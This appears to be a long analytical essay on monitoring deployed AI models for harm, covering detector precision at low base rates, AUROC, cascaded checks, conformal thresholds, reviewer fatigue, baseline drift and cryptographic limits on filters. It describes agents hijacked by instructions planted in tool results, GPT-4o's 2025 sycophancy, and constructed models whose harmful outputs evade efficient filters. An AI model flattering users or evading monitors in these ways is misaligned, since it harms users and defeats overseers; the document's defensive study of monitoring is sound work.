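Alfano and colleagues' activation probe has a headline detection rate of 93.1% at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless traffic. Measured rates of harmful items vary widely with the harm, the product and the unit, but if one item in 10,000 is harmful, ten million items include 1,000 harmful ones, and the probe flags 931 of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 499,950 harmless items. Its precision is therefore 0.19%, or one true alarm in every 538.

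For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in 100,000 without any loss of detection. A higher prevalence would also raise precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, reports precision at a prevalence of 8%, an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious. At that prevalence, the probe's precision would be about 62%. But as the paper notes, the share of queries that are malicious is not the share of model behaviour that is harmful.

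This example is only an illustration, because one headline rate is per chunk and the other is per trace. Alfano and colleagues also report figures that allow both rates to use the same unit. The last column below applies the formula to those figures, assuming in each row that one item in 10,000 is harmful.

| Unit | Harmless items used | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
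| Chunks | All in the test set | 93.1% | 10.83% | 0.09% |
| Chunks | Only those in wholly harmless traces | 93.1% | 0.80% | 1.2% |
| Traces | All in the test set | 94.1% | 5.44% | 0.17% |
| Traces | Ordinary coding sessions from another data set | 94.1% | 0.56% | 1.7% |

Precision changes about tenfold depending on which harmless chunks are used to measure the false positive rate. Nearly half of the traces in the test set contain harm, and the probe flags 21% of the harmless chunks in those traces. Some of these false alarms may be correct, since the researchers checked them and many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. In real traffic, almost all chunks would come from wholly harmless traces, so the 0.80% false positive rate for those traces is a better guide than the 10.83% rate for all harmless chunks in the test set. Even at the lower rate, about 99% of the alarms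 would be false.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the probe then misses more harmful traces. At the strictest setting that Alfano and colleagues report, the probe flagged three of the 3,217 coding sessions (0.09%) and detected 80.2% of harmful traces. Those rates would give a precision of about 8%.

### What a high AUROC can hide

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harm than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

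They then tested their own detectors on agents that an attacker had hijacked by planting instructions in tool call results. One detector had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, with about 12 false alarms for each true one. That precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when they changed only the number of difficult cases among the harmless sessions. If half of the sessions were attacks, its precision at the same threshold would be about 80%.

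AUROC hides this because it doesn't depend on prevalence and weights all false positive rates from 0 to 100% equally. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, an operator can rarely tolerate a false positive rate above 1 in 1,000. Performance below that rate contributes at most 0.001 to the AUROC.

In a set of ten million items, 1,000 of them harmful, a detector might score 1% of the harmless items above every harmful one and the other 99% below. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but it would flag 99,990 harmless items before the first harmful one. A second detector might score 80% of the harmful items above every harmless one and be unable to tell the other 20% from harmless items. Its AUROC would be only 0.90, but it could find 800 harmful items without a false alarm.

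Alfano and colleagues found a milder case when they tested monitors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. Their probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, while the language model GLM-5.3 Flash had 0.957. But at their strict settings, the probe detected 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while GLM detected 62.2% and flagged 0.27%. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the probe's precision would be about 0.3% and GLM's about 2.3%. GLM's figure is rough because it rests on two false alarms.

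### Looking for unspecified harm

Monitors other than anomaly detectors can also look for harm that nobody has described in advance, but they do worse without a description. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) asked language models to judge whether replies contained hidden manipulation, such as undisclosed advertising or emotional pressure. When the prompt described the type of manipulation, GPT-4.1 flagged 10% of harmless replies and missed 12% of manipulative ones. When the prompt mentioned only manipulation in general, it flagged 19% and missed 20%. If 1% of replies were manipulative, about 8% of flagged replies would be manipulative with the description and about 4% without it.

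With the general prompt, other models traded off false alarms against misses differently. OpenAI's o3 flagged 3% of harmless replies and missed 52% of manipulative ones, while Claude Opus 4 flagged 66% and missed 2%. The newer GPT-5.4 flagged 10% and missed 27%. Srivastav and colleagues expect detection to be harder in real use, because they had small models produce the manipulative replies on purpose and made the manipulation overt.

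### A second, costlier check

A common reply to the base-rate argument is to add a second check that runs only on what the first one flags, as in the cascade at Google DeepMind. The second check can be slow and expensive because it runs on far fewer items. In the probe example, it would process 500,881 items instead of ten million.

Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones. That leaves 838 true alarms and 500 false ones, a precision of about 63%. But detection falls from 93.1% to 83.8%, because the second check discards some true alarms and can't recover anything the first one missed.

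Some monitors achieve a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on ordinary traffic. Alfano and colleagues ran three language models on the 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and each model flagged between zero and three of them. In a cascade, however, the second check runs only on items that the first check flagged, and it may flag the harmless ones for the same reasons.

For example, a penetration tester's request may contain words like "exploit" and "payload". If both checks react to those words, the second will flag many of the same harmless requests as the first. If the second check kept 10% of the false alarms, 49,995 would remain and precision would be 1.6%. If it kept all of them, precision would not improve.

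Two checks can also share blind spots. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that models and their monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Every monitor tested showed this pattern in its flag rates. Adjusting only the part of one monitor's internal activity that represented explicitness could also change its verdict. Some experiments used a single model, and all the requests were single messages in English, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

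Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100. A monitor that flags 95% of the refused requests and 30% of the answered ones flags 88.5% of all the requests, but it misses 70 of the 100 that led to harmful outputs.

To find the precision of a cascade, an operator has to measure the second check's rates on a labelled sample of the first check's alarms, instead of multiplying rates that each check achieved separately. Two checks are most useful together if they rely on different evidence.

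### Controlling false alarms statistically

An operator can also choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a simple way to do this while a model is still producing its output. A separate model, the verifier, rates how safe the output looks at each step, which can be a token, a stage of a calculation or a whole reply in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a rating falls below the threshold λ.

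To choose λ, the operator needs a labelled sample of past outputs. Let n be the number of harmless outputs in the sample, R(λ) the share of them that would set off an alarm, and ε the highest false positive rate that the operator will accept. The method picks the largest λ for which:

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

This means the number of false alarms in the sample, plus one, must be at most ε × (n + 1). With 999 harmless outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms in the sample.

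The guarantee is that at most a share ε of harmless outputs will set off an alarm, on average over the samples the operator might have drawn. A stricter version makes the limit hold with a chosen probability, such as 90%, for the sample actually drawn. Both versions count whole outputs, so they still cover a long conversation with many chances for a false alarm.

The guarantee requires the sample to come from the same distribution as live traffic, so it can fail when users change what they ask for. It doesn't cover precision, because the calculation leaves out how common harmful outputs are. Low limits on the false alarm rate also require large samples. For a limit of 9 in 100,000, the operator would need more than 11,000 labelled harmless outputs, even if none of them set off an alarm.

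Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. The first, MATH, contains math problems, and a wrong solution counts as "unsafe". Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and a Mistral model solved 26%. The second, FineHarm, contains single exchanges with harmful and harmless replies. The third contains longer conversations between an Anthropic model and people hired to try to make it misbehave.

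False alarms stayed within the limits on all three. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the verifier was trained on examples from the same data set, but stayed below 80% on the attack conversations, where the verifier was the general-purpose safety classifier Llama Guard. Another test on MATH replaced the verifier with the probability of the least likely token in each step. With the limit on false alarms at about 30%, detection fell from more than 90% to around 50%.

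The method was about as good at detection as a more complicated statistical test and raised its alarms earlier, typically about halfway through a wrong solution. An operator can also use it to limit the share of unsafe outputs the monitor misses, but then has to accept whatever false positive rate results.

### People who look for rare things

If a person reads the probe's alarms, only one in 538 will be about something harmful. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people searching pictures can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most 10% of the pictures contain one. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is probably not the only cause.

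Experience does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport security officers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that fewer than 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

Boredom may be part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

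Remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one group of researchers, including having two people search together, forcing slower answers and adding some common targets. The only one that helped was interrupting the long stretches of rare targets with short bursts of frequent ones, with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. An operator could try something similar by mixing known harmful replies into the review queue, though these experiments used pictures rather than text.

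If reviewers missed 40% of the probe's 931 true alarms, they would find only about 559 of the 1,000 harmful items. After the hypothetical second check, most of the alarms in their queue would be true, and the low-prevalence effect should largely disappear. Better precision could therefore help reviewers catch more harmful items as well as save them time.

### AI reviewers

A language model that judges each item separately doesn't have the earlier items in its context, so a long run of harmless ones shouldn't lower its detection rate. This fits the results for toxic comments, where the Llama model's detection rate was 98% at both prevalences.

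Detection did depend on prevalence when Ghorbanpour and Fraser put many sentences into one prompt. They gave three open models numbered lists of up to 200 sentences and asked them to identify the harmful ones. When the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, both detection and precision fell. The models still flagged about the right number of sentences but often chose the wrong ones, so an operator who watched only the flag rate might not notice the problem. Current monitors may do better, because the sentences in this test were unrelated and the models had only seven or eight billion parameters.

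More recently, *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on transcripts of agents at work. The transcripts ranged from 2 to 64 turns, with the information the monitor needed in the middle. Two of the monitors were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short transcripts did not predict the drop. The experiment varied length rather than prevalence, but a longer transcript also surrounds the important line with more irrelevant ones.

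*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) varied rarity by making a tool fail at rates from 1 in 5 down to 1 in 10,000. It measured the length of three small models' explanations of a failure and the models' stated confidence, not how often they detected one. No failures occurred at the three lowest rates in the main experiment, so Mao had to force them in a second one. Without forcing, a test at 1 in 10,000 would need about a million trials to produce a hundred failures.

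## Whether there is a clean and stable record of normal behaviour

An anomaly detector compares each new item with its baseline, so it works poorly if the baseline is bad. The home camera's detector works because its thirty days of recorded traffic are clean, representative and stable. "Clean" means the record contains no attacks, or too few to affect the scores. "Representative" means it covers the harmless things the camera will do in use, in roughly the right proportions. "Stable" means the camera's harmless behaviour stays much the same after the recording ends.

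If the record of normal behaviour contains harmful examples, the detector may miss similar harm later. An unrepresentative or outdated record usually causes false alarms, because the detector scores harmless behaviour missing from it as unusual.

Gates and Taylor found that intrusion researchers often took all three conditions for granted. Many used simulated traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had produced in the late 1990s. Its normal traffic was free of attacks by design but lacked much of the variety of real networks. Real traffic had that variety but was not clean. One team had to screen traffic from a live network heavily to remove scans before training a detector on it.

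### Devices with few functions

The case for a reliable baseline is strongest for simple devices, because their makers can declare normal behaviour in advance. Under an internet standard called Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), a maker publishes a file listing the connections its device needs, and the network can block everything else. *Detecting Anomalous Microflows in IoT Volumetric Attacks via Dynamic Monitoring* (Hamza, Habibi Gharakheili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a smart plug that looks up internet addresses, checks the time, contacts its maker's server, communicates with a phone app and exchanges occasional test messages with the router and the app.

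An infected device cannot contaminate a profile that its maker wrote, and the maker can revise the profile when it changes the device's software. But Hamza and colleagues report that makers had not yet supplied any profiles. The researchers generated their own for 28 devices from recorded traffic. If a recording includes malicious traffic, a profile made this way could treat that traffic as normal.

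Harmful behaviour can also match a correct profile of normal behaviour. MUD rules allow or deny a connection without limiting how much traffic it carries, so an attacker can flood a device with permitted messages. Hamza and colleagues therefore added a detector that learns the normal volume of traffic under each rule.

Simple devices behave regularly enough for anomaly detection to work. Sivanathan (2019), in *IoT Behavioral Monitoring via Network Traffic Analysis*, identified 28 devices from their traffic with over 99% accuracy. A later model in the same thesis detected attacks and software updates in ten devices with over 94% accuracy. Most software updates are harmless, so someone still has to work out whether each detected change is an attack or an update.

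Watanabe, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024) state in *Self-adaptive Traffic Anomaly Detection System for IoT Smart Home Environments* that false positives increase as device behaviour diversifies. They cite a 2017 review for this and did not measure it themselves. They say smart speakers are hard to profile because the traffic depends on what each user asks for.

A rule of thumb from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing suggests why this should be so. The chance that the next item is of a type missing from the baseline is roughly:

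number of types that appear exactly once / number of items in the baseline

The camera's record has two types of message, and both appear many times, so the estimated share of future messages that will be of a new type is zero. Suppose a smart speaker's record contains 4,000 requests, and 400 of them are of types that appear only once. About one in ten future requests will be of a new type. A detector that flags every new type will have a false positive rate of about 10%, even if nobody attacks the speaker.

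### What people ask a general-purpose model

A chatbot's traffic is far more varied than a smart speaker's. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from the full chat histories exported by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and grouped them by topic separately for each country. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, while health and wellness was the largest in India and Brazil. Self-reflection and emotional conversations were among the top five topics in Brazil but outside the top fifteen in the other three countries. A detector whose baseline came from Brazilian conversations would probably score many ordinary Pakistani ones as unusual.

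The participants were paid volunteers from a crowdwork site, so the exact percentages do not describe whole countries. Those in Brazil were older than those in India and Pakistan, so some of the differences may come from age. This matters little to an operator, whose baseline has to cover users of all ages.

Language also varies with the kind of conversation. Among the Indian participants, 89% of conversations that asked ChatGPT to perform a task were in English, compared with 69% of those that mainly expressed feelings or reflections. An operator who built a baseline from English conversations alone would leave out a larger share of the emotional conversations than of the task-based ones.

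Usage also changes over time. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report on how people use Claude that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A detector with a baseline from May could easily mistake that surge for an attack.

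Operators can correct for weekends and tax deadlines because they recur, but other changes are harder to predict. In an earlier report, Anthropic (2026) compared samples of Claude.ai conversations taken three months apart.

| Share of Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |

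Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and notes that a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. ChatGPT's users have also changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports growth across age groups and in more countries. OpenAI also found that, among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained the most in relative share since July 2023.

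A separate baseline for each user would not solve the problem, because users change their habits. Search Engine Journal reports an analysis in which people who had used ChatGPT for six months sent about 50% more messages a day and tried twice as many different tasks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations that mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points within users, and rose for 81% of them.

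However, almost all the tasks in Anthropic's February sample had appeared in earlier samples, so the mix of tasks had changed much more than the range. A change in the mix has little effect on a bar-chart score. Assuming all the remaining conversations were for work, work was the tallest bar in both months, at 46%. A coursework conversation would then have scored 0.38 (log(46/19)) in November and 0.58 (log(46/12)) in February, and no sensible threshold would lie between those scores.

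Anthropic sorted conversations using a catalogue of occupational tasks, which is far too coarse for finding harm. Requests to repair an ordinary program and to repair a computer virus could fall under the same task. Finer categories would separate the two, but many would appear only once in the baseline, and new ones would keep turning up. An operator therefore has to choose between a stable baseline that groups harmful and harmless conversations together and a detailed one that soon goes out of date.

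New products change the traffic further. Anthropic's June report says that Claude sessions are increasingly long tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and that the company had to adapt its research methods. A typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of conversation, while the typical session that produces one in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a single human prompt. A baseline built from chats would therefore be a poor guide to what is normal in Claude Code sessions.

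### A support assistant with fixed tools

Many companies use a language model for one narrow purpose, and such a model falls somewhere between the camera and the general chatbot. Suppose a shop's assistant has four tools, which let it look up an order, change a delivery address, refund up to €50 and pass the customer to a member of staff. The shop can list the permitted tools and their limits in advance, much as a maker lists a smart plug's connections. It can then record how often the assistant normally uses each tool and in what order.

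Assuming a good baseline is most defensible for such an assistant, because the shop controls much of what determines normal behaviour. The shop chooses the tools and standing instructions, and can often decide when to move to a new version of the model. Its customers also ask about a limited range of things.

Some indirect evidence suggests that business use is narrower. Companies use Anthropic's API to build Claude into their own products, and a good deal of its traffic is customer service work, such as automated help with payments and billing. In February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic, compared with 19% on Claude.ai. The API figure covers many companies and includes coding agents, so the range of tasks for a single support assistant may well be much narrower.

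The shop cannot simply borrow another company's baseline, because monitoring depends heavily on the particular use, which Rao and colleagues describe as a barrier in their NIST report on monitoring. Participants in the workshops behind the report also found it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, which can change an assistant's behaviour even if its tools stay the same.

The baseline is also better for tool calls than for text. An assistant that refunds the same order a hundred times is using a permitted tool, but the shop can catch this by counting refunds per order. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that a faulty heater is safe, it may not call any tool, and the reply may look like thousands of harmless ones.

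### How harm in the baseline becomes normal

Suppose an attacker had already infected the home camera when the router began its thirty-day recording. A few times during the month, the camera sends a stolen file to the attacker's address. These files are all the same size, and the camera sends nothing else of that size.

With a clean baseline, both the address and the size would be new, and each stolen file would score 8, well above the threshold of 6. But the detector builds its charts from everything in the record, so the attacker's address now has a bar of its own, and so does the size of the files. If there were five such messages, each bar is 5/4,320 as high as the tallest one. The score of the next stolen file is therefore:

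2 × log(4,320/5) = 5.9

This score is below the threshold, so the detector raises no alert, however many more files the camera sends. Four messages would have given a score of 6.07 and triggered an alert. About 0.1% of the record was enough to hide the attack. Harm can contaminate the baseline even when it is rare, and a detector learns it as normal even more easily when it is common from the start, as the sexualised images were during Grok's surge.

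Some researchers try to clean the baseline automatically. Gates and Taylor describe a method that keeps only the connection patterns that appear on three different days, on the assumption that attacks do not persist. This would remove a single break-in but keep a fault that affects the system every day, and it might discard harmless events that happen once a month.

Alternatively, people can check a sample. By the rule of three, finding no harmful replies among 3,000 would put the upper bound on the rate of harm in the baseline at 0.1%. Reading them at a minute each takes 50 hours, which a shop could manage for its support assistant. For a general-purpose model, the same sample gives a much looser bound for each group of users. If 1% of the replies are in Burmese, the sample contains about 30 of them, and the upper bound for Burmese is about 10%. Reviewers also need to read the language,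 and users may object to anyone reading their conversations. Operators have to do this checking before they can trust their data, whereas researchers who test detectors on a model's activations can usually start from data they already trust.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety concern because of the possible effects on mental health and risky behaviour.

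Several changes may have contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy. One was a new reward signal, a score used in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and a single default personality, so a change in its behaviour could affect much of its traffic at once.

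OpenAI did not publish the share of replies that were sycophantic, so this example of how an anomaly detector would have scored them uses invented numbers. Suppose that when users describe a reckless plan, the old version praises it 10% of the time and the new version 60%. If the baseline comes from the new version, praise is the tallest bar in the histogram and scores 0. A cautious reply, at 40%, scores log(60/40), or 0.18, so the detector rates the better reply as more anomalous.

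If the baseline comes from the old version, a reply with praise scores log(90/10), or 0.95. That is still too low to raise an alert about a single reply, since one in ten of the old replies contained praise. But the operator can compare samples of replies from the two versions. Among 1,000 replies from each, about 100 from the old version and 600 from the new would contain praise. Even a rise from 10% to 13% would be about twice the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between such samples.

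A comparison between versions can therefore reveal a shift that no single reply would show, provided it measures the right thing. Before the release, OpenAI compared versions in a test with a small number of users, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of usage. The users seemed to like the new version, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback had also helped train the model to please people. OpenAI concluded that these tests lacked the right signals. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off.

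The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday, after looking at early usage, internal signals and user feedback, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version. A monitor that took those first days as its new baseline would have learned sycophancy as normal. The rule that keeps only patterns found on three different days would not have helped, because the model was sycophantic on each of those days.

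Even with good measures, comparing versions shows only what has changed, so it misses any fault that both versions share. It also picks up harmless changes, and most updates are meant to change something. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

### Detecting drift without ground truth

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the data after a detector's baseline period ends. Rao and colleagues' report, NIST AI 800-4, lists drift among the main barriers to checking whether a deployed system still works as intended. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers to document what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often their monitors fail.

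Participants asked how to detect when a model has become stale, whether anyone had established performance baselines, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. They also pointed out that some kinds of performance need tracking over a long period, which takes extra logging and time.

The report treats the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable labels for which outputs were correct or harmful, as a separate barrier. One paper that Rao and colleagues quote describes such labels as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. Operators can detect a change in their data without labels, but they usually need labels to tell whether the change is harmful. For example, coursework's share on Claude.ai fell from 19% to 12%, a drop far too large to be chance in samples of a million conversations, but the percentages don't show whether Claude's answers became better or worse.

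An operator can check whether a change in outputs comes from the model or from its users by giving the same fixed set of prompts to the old and new versions. Because the requests are the same, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the model. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. But fixed prompts go out of date as people start to use the model for new things. OpenAI wrote that it was seeing more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier.

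### Retraining the baseline

The obvious response to drift is to update the baseline regularly. Denning proposed giving more weight to recent behaviour, but Gates and Taylor complain that later researchers usually did not explain how they would retrain their detectors.

Watanabe and colleagues compared a detector trained once, on the first hour of smart-home traffic, with one retrained every hour on the previous hour's traffic. The retrained detector was more accurate in all three experiments. On the last hour of a two-week trial, all seven learning algorithms did slightly or clearly worse when trained on all the data since the start than when trained on only the last week's.

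However, their detector was a classifier trained on labelled attacks, which makes retraining safer. The attacks came from a honeypot, a decoy with no legitimate users, so the researchers could label any outside computer that contacted it as malicious. An operator has no similarly easy way to collect fresh examples of sycophancy. The system also labelled computers that communicated with the home's own devices as benign, so if an attacker had already hijacked one of those devices, the attacker's computer could have entered the training data as benign.

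An anomaly detector without labels can absorb harm that grows slowly. Suppose an operator tracks the share of replies that praise reckless plans and updates the baseline b every week with the new share x:

new b = (1 − w) × old b + w × x

The weight w sets how quickly the baseline follows the traffic. If the share grows by a fraction g each week, the ratio of each new share to the previous baseline rises and levels off at 1 + g/w. If the monitor raises an alert when a new share is more than 20% above the baseline, it misses the growth as long as g is at most 0.2 × w.

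With w = 1, the baseline is last week's share, and sycophantic replies could grow by 15% a week, from 1% to 16% of the total in twenty weeks, without triggering an alert. With w = 0.1, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the latest share each week. Growth of 15% a week would soon trigger an alert, but growth of 2% a week would not, even though it would nearly triple the share in a year. With w = 0, the baseline is fixed, and both rates of growth would eventually trigger an alert.

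A fixed baseline would also flag harmless growth. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, conversations that mainly express feelings or reflections rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth over three years. Sycophantic replies could increase at the same slow rate, so the operator has to read some of the conversations to tell the two apart.

Retraining only on items that raised no alert doesn't solve this. Harm that the detector missed still enters the baseline. Harmless new uses that raised an alert are excluded, so they keep raising alerts.

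A better arrangement is to keep two baselines, a recent one for finding sudden changes and an older one, which people have checked, for measuring how far the traffic has moved. When the two diverge, somebody should review a sample before the new behaviour is added to the checked baseline. For a shop's support assistant, this might mean a few hours' reading after each update. For a general-purpose model, the two will diverge all the time, in many languages and for mostly harmless reasons, so the reviewers will have to choose which changes to review first.

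## What it takes for harmful outputs to be distinguishable

Even a clean and current baseline contains only harmless behaviour, so a detector trained on it has no examples of harm to learn from. Whether it can work depends on the sense in which harmful outputs are distinguishable. They are distinguishable in principle if some detector can tell them from harmless ones better than chance, however slow it is and however much information about harm it uses. They are distinguishable in reasonable time if a detector fast enough for live traffic can do so. They are distinguishable from normal data alone if a fast detector can do so after training only on harmless outputs.

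Each of these claims is stronger than the one before. A trained classifier works only if harmful outputs can be distinguished in reasonable time. For anomaly detection, it must also be possible to distinguish them using only normal data.

### The best possible detector

Suppose the shop with the support assistant knew exactly how often each pattern of tool calls occurs in harmless and in harmful conversations.

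| Pattern of tool calls | Share of harmless | Share of harmful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup only | 70% | 10% | 0.14 |
| Address change | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Refund | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Address change and refund | 1% | 40% | 40 |

Let h₀(x) be the share of harmless conversations with pattern x and h₁(x) the share of harmful ones. The last column is the likelihood ratio, h₁(x)/h₀(x). The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are:

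TV = ½ × Σ |h₁(x) − h₀(x)|

Here it is half the sum of 60%, 0%, 21% and 39%, which is 60%. It would be 0% if the two columns were identical and 100% if no pattern appeared in both.

The total variation distance is also the largest gap any detector can achieve between its detection rate and its false positive rate. Flagging a pattern adds h₁(x) to the detection rate and h₀(x) to the false positive rate, so it widens the gap only if the ratio h₁(x)/h₀(x) is above 1. Flagging both patterns with a refund is therefore the best choice, with a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. Harmful outputs are distinguishable in principle whenever the distance is above zero, which is a very weak condition.

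Operators usually want to limit false alarms rather than maximise this gap. The likelihood-ratio test flags the items with the highest ratios first and stops at the limit. *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that no other test with the same false positive rate detects more harmful outputs.

The reason is that false positives are limited, so the shop does best by flagging the patterns that add the most detections per false positive. Flagging a pattern raises the false positive rate by the share of harmless outputs that fit it, and the detection rate by the share of harmful outputs that fit it. With a limit of 10%, the shop can flag both refund patterns. If it used the 9 points of false positives from ordinary refunds to flag address changes instead, it would gain 9 points of detection rather than 30.

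The likelihood ratio also limits precision, because a flag can multiply the odds of harm by at most 40, the highest ratio in the table. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that uses only these patterns can have a precision of at most 0.4%.

In practice, nobody gives the shop the harmful column. A trained classifier in effect estimates the ratio from labelled examples.

### Detectors with limited time

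The likelihood-ratio test may need more computation than anyone has. Suppose a program stretches a secret 128-bit key into a string of 1,000 bits. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the total variation distance between its strings and truly random ones is almost 100%. A detector with unlimited time could tell them apart by trying every key. At a billion keys a second, this would take about 10²² years, and cryptographers know of no practical shortcut if the program is well designed.

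*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove limits on filters, which monitor a model's prompts or outputs without access to its internal workings. Its main theorem is that an attacker can write prompts that make a model produce harmful outputs and that no filter can distinguish from innocent prompts.

The theorem has several conditions:

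- Innocent prompts are varied.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but nobody else can open without a set amount of computation.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues construct for the purpose. It opens a puzzle hidden in the prompt and follows the instructions inside.

They consider the speed condition realistic, because an operator who could train a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the untrusted model. If the model and the attacker cooperate, for example by sharing a secret key, the limit also holds for much slower filters and needs weaker cryptographic assumptions.

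A second theorem concerns outputs: for any model, there is another of similar speed that produces harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. This applies only where harm is hard to judge from the output, since a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to check. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded.

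Both theorems prove that such models exist, but not that ordinary models resemble them. Ball and colleagues accept that their construction may be contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited contrived-looking weaknesses before, as in the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The theorems rule out a filter that uses little compute and is guaranteed to work for every model. Experiments still have to test how well filters work on deployed models. The same is true of monitors that read a model's activations, where hidden backdoors raise a related problem.

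### What low density assumes

An anomaly detector has an estimate of h₀ but none of h₁, so it cannot calculate the ratio. Most detectors instead flag items where h₀ is low. For continuous data, h₀ is a density, which measures how closely packed the data are around a point. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the aim as finding the smallest region that contains a chosen share of normal data, such as 95%, and treats everything outside it as an anomaly.

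For the shop, flagging the rarest 10% of harmless conversations gives the same result as the likelihood-ratio test, because the two rarest patterns also have the two highest ratios. But suppose the main harm were that the assistant revealed other customers' details during order lookups, and 90% of harmful conversations contained only lookups. The detector would then flag lookup-only conversations last, even though they would be the most suspicious.

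Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, show what such a detector assumes about anomalies. A density is always relative to some reference distribution, µ. Let h(x) be the density of normal data relative to µ, and suppose the detector flags x when h(x) is at most a threshold ρ. Now suppose somebody mixes the normal data with artificial data from µ, adding ρ artificial items for each real one. The chance that an item at x is real is:

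h(x) / (h(x) + ρ)

This is above one half exactly when h(x) is above ρ. Flagging low-density points is therefore equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test between normal data and anomalies distributed according to µ. Steinwart and colleagues write that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ". Many popular methods implicitly assume that µ is uniform, so anomalies are equally likely anywhere.

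Scott and Blanchard point out that low-density detection is optimal if anomalies are uniformly distributed but can otherwise perform arbitrarily poorly. Uniformity is an odd assumption for text because almost all possible strings of letters are gibberish. A detector that assumes it is mostly suited to catching gibberish, while harmful replies are usually fluent.

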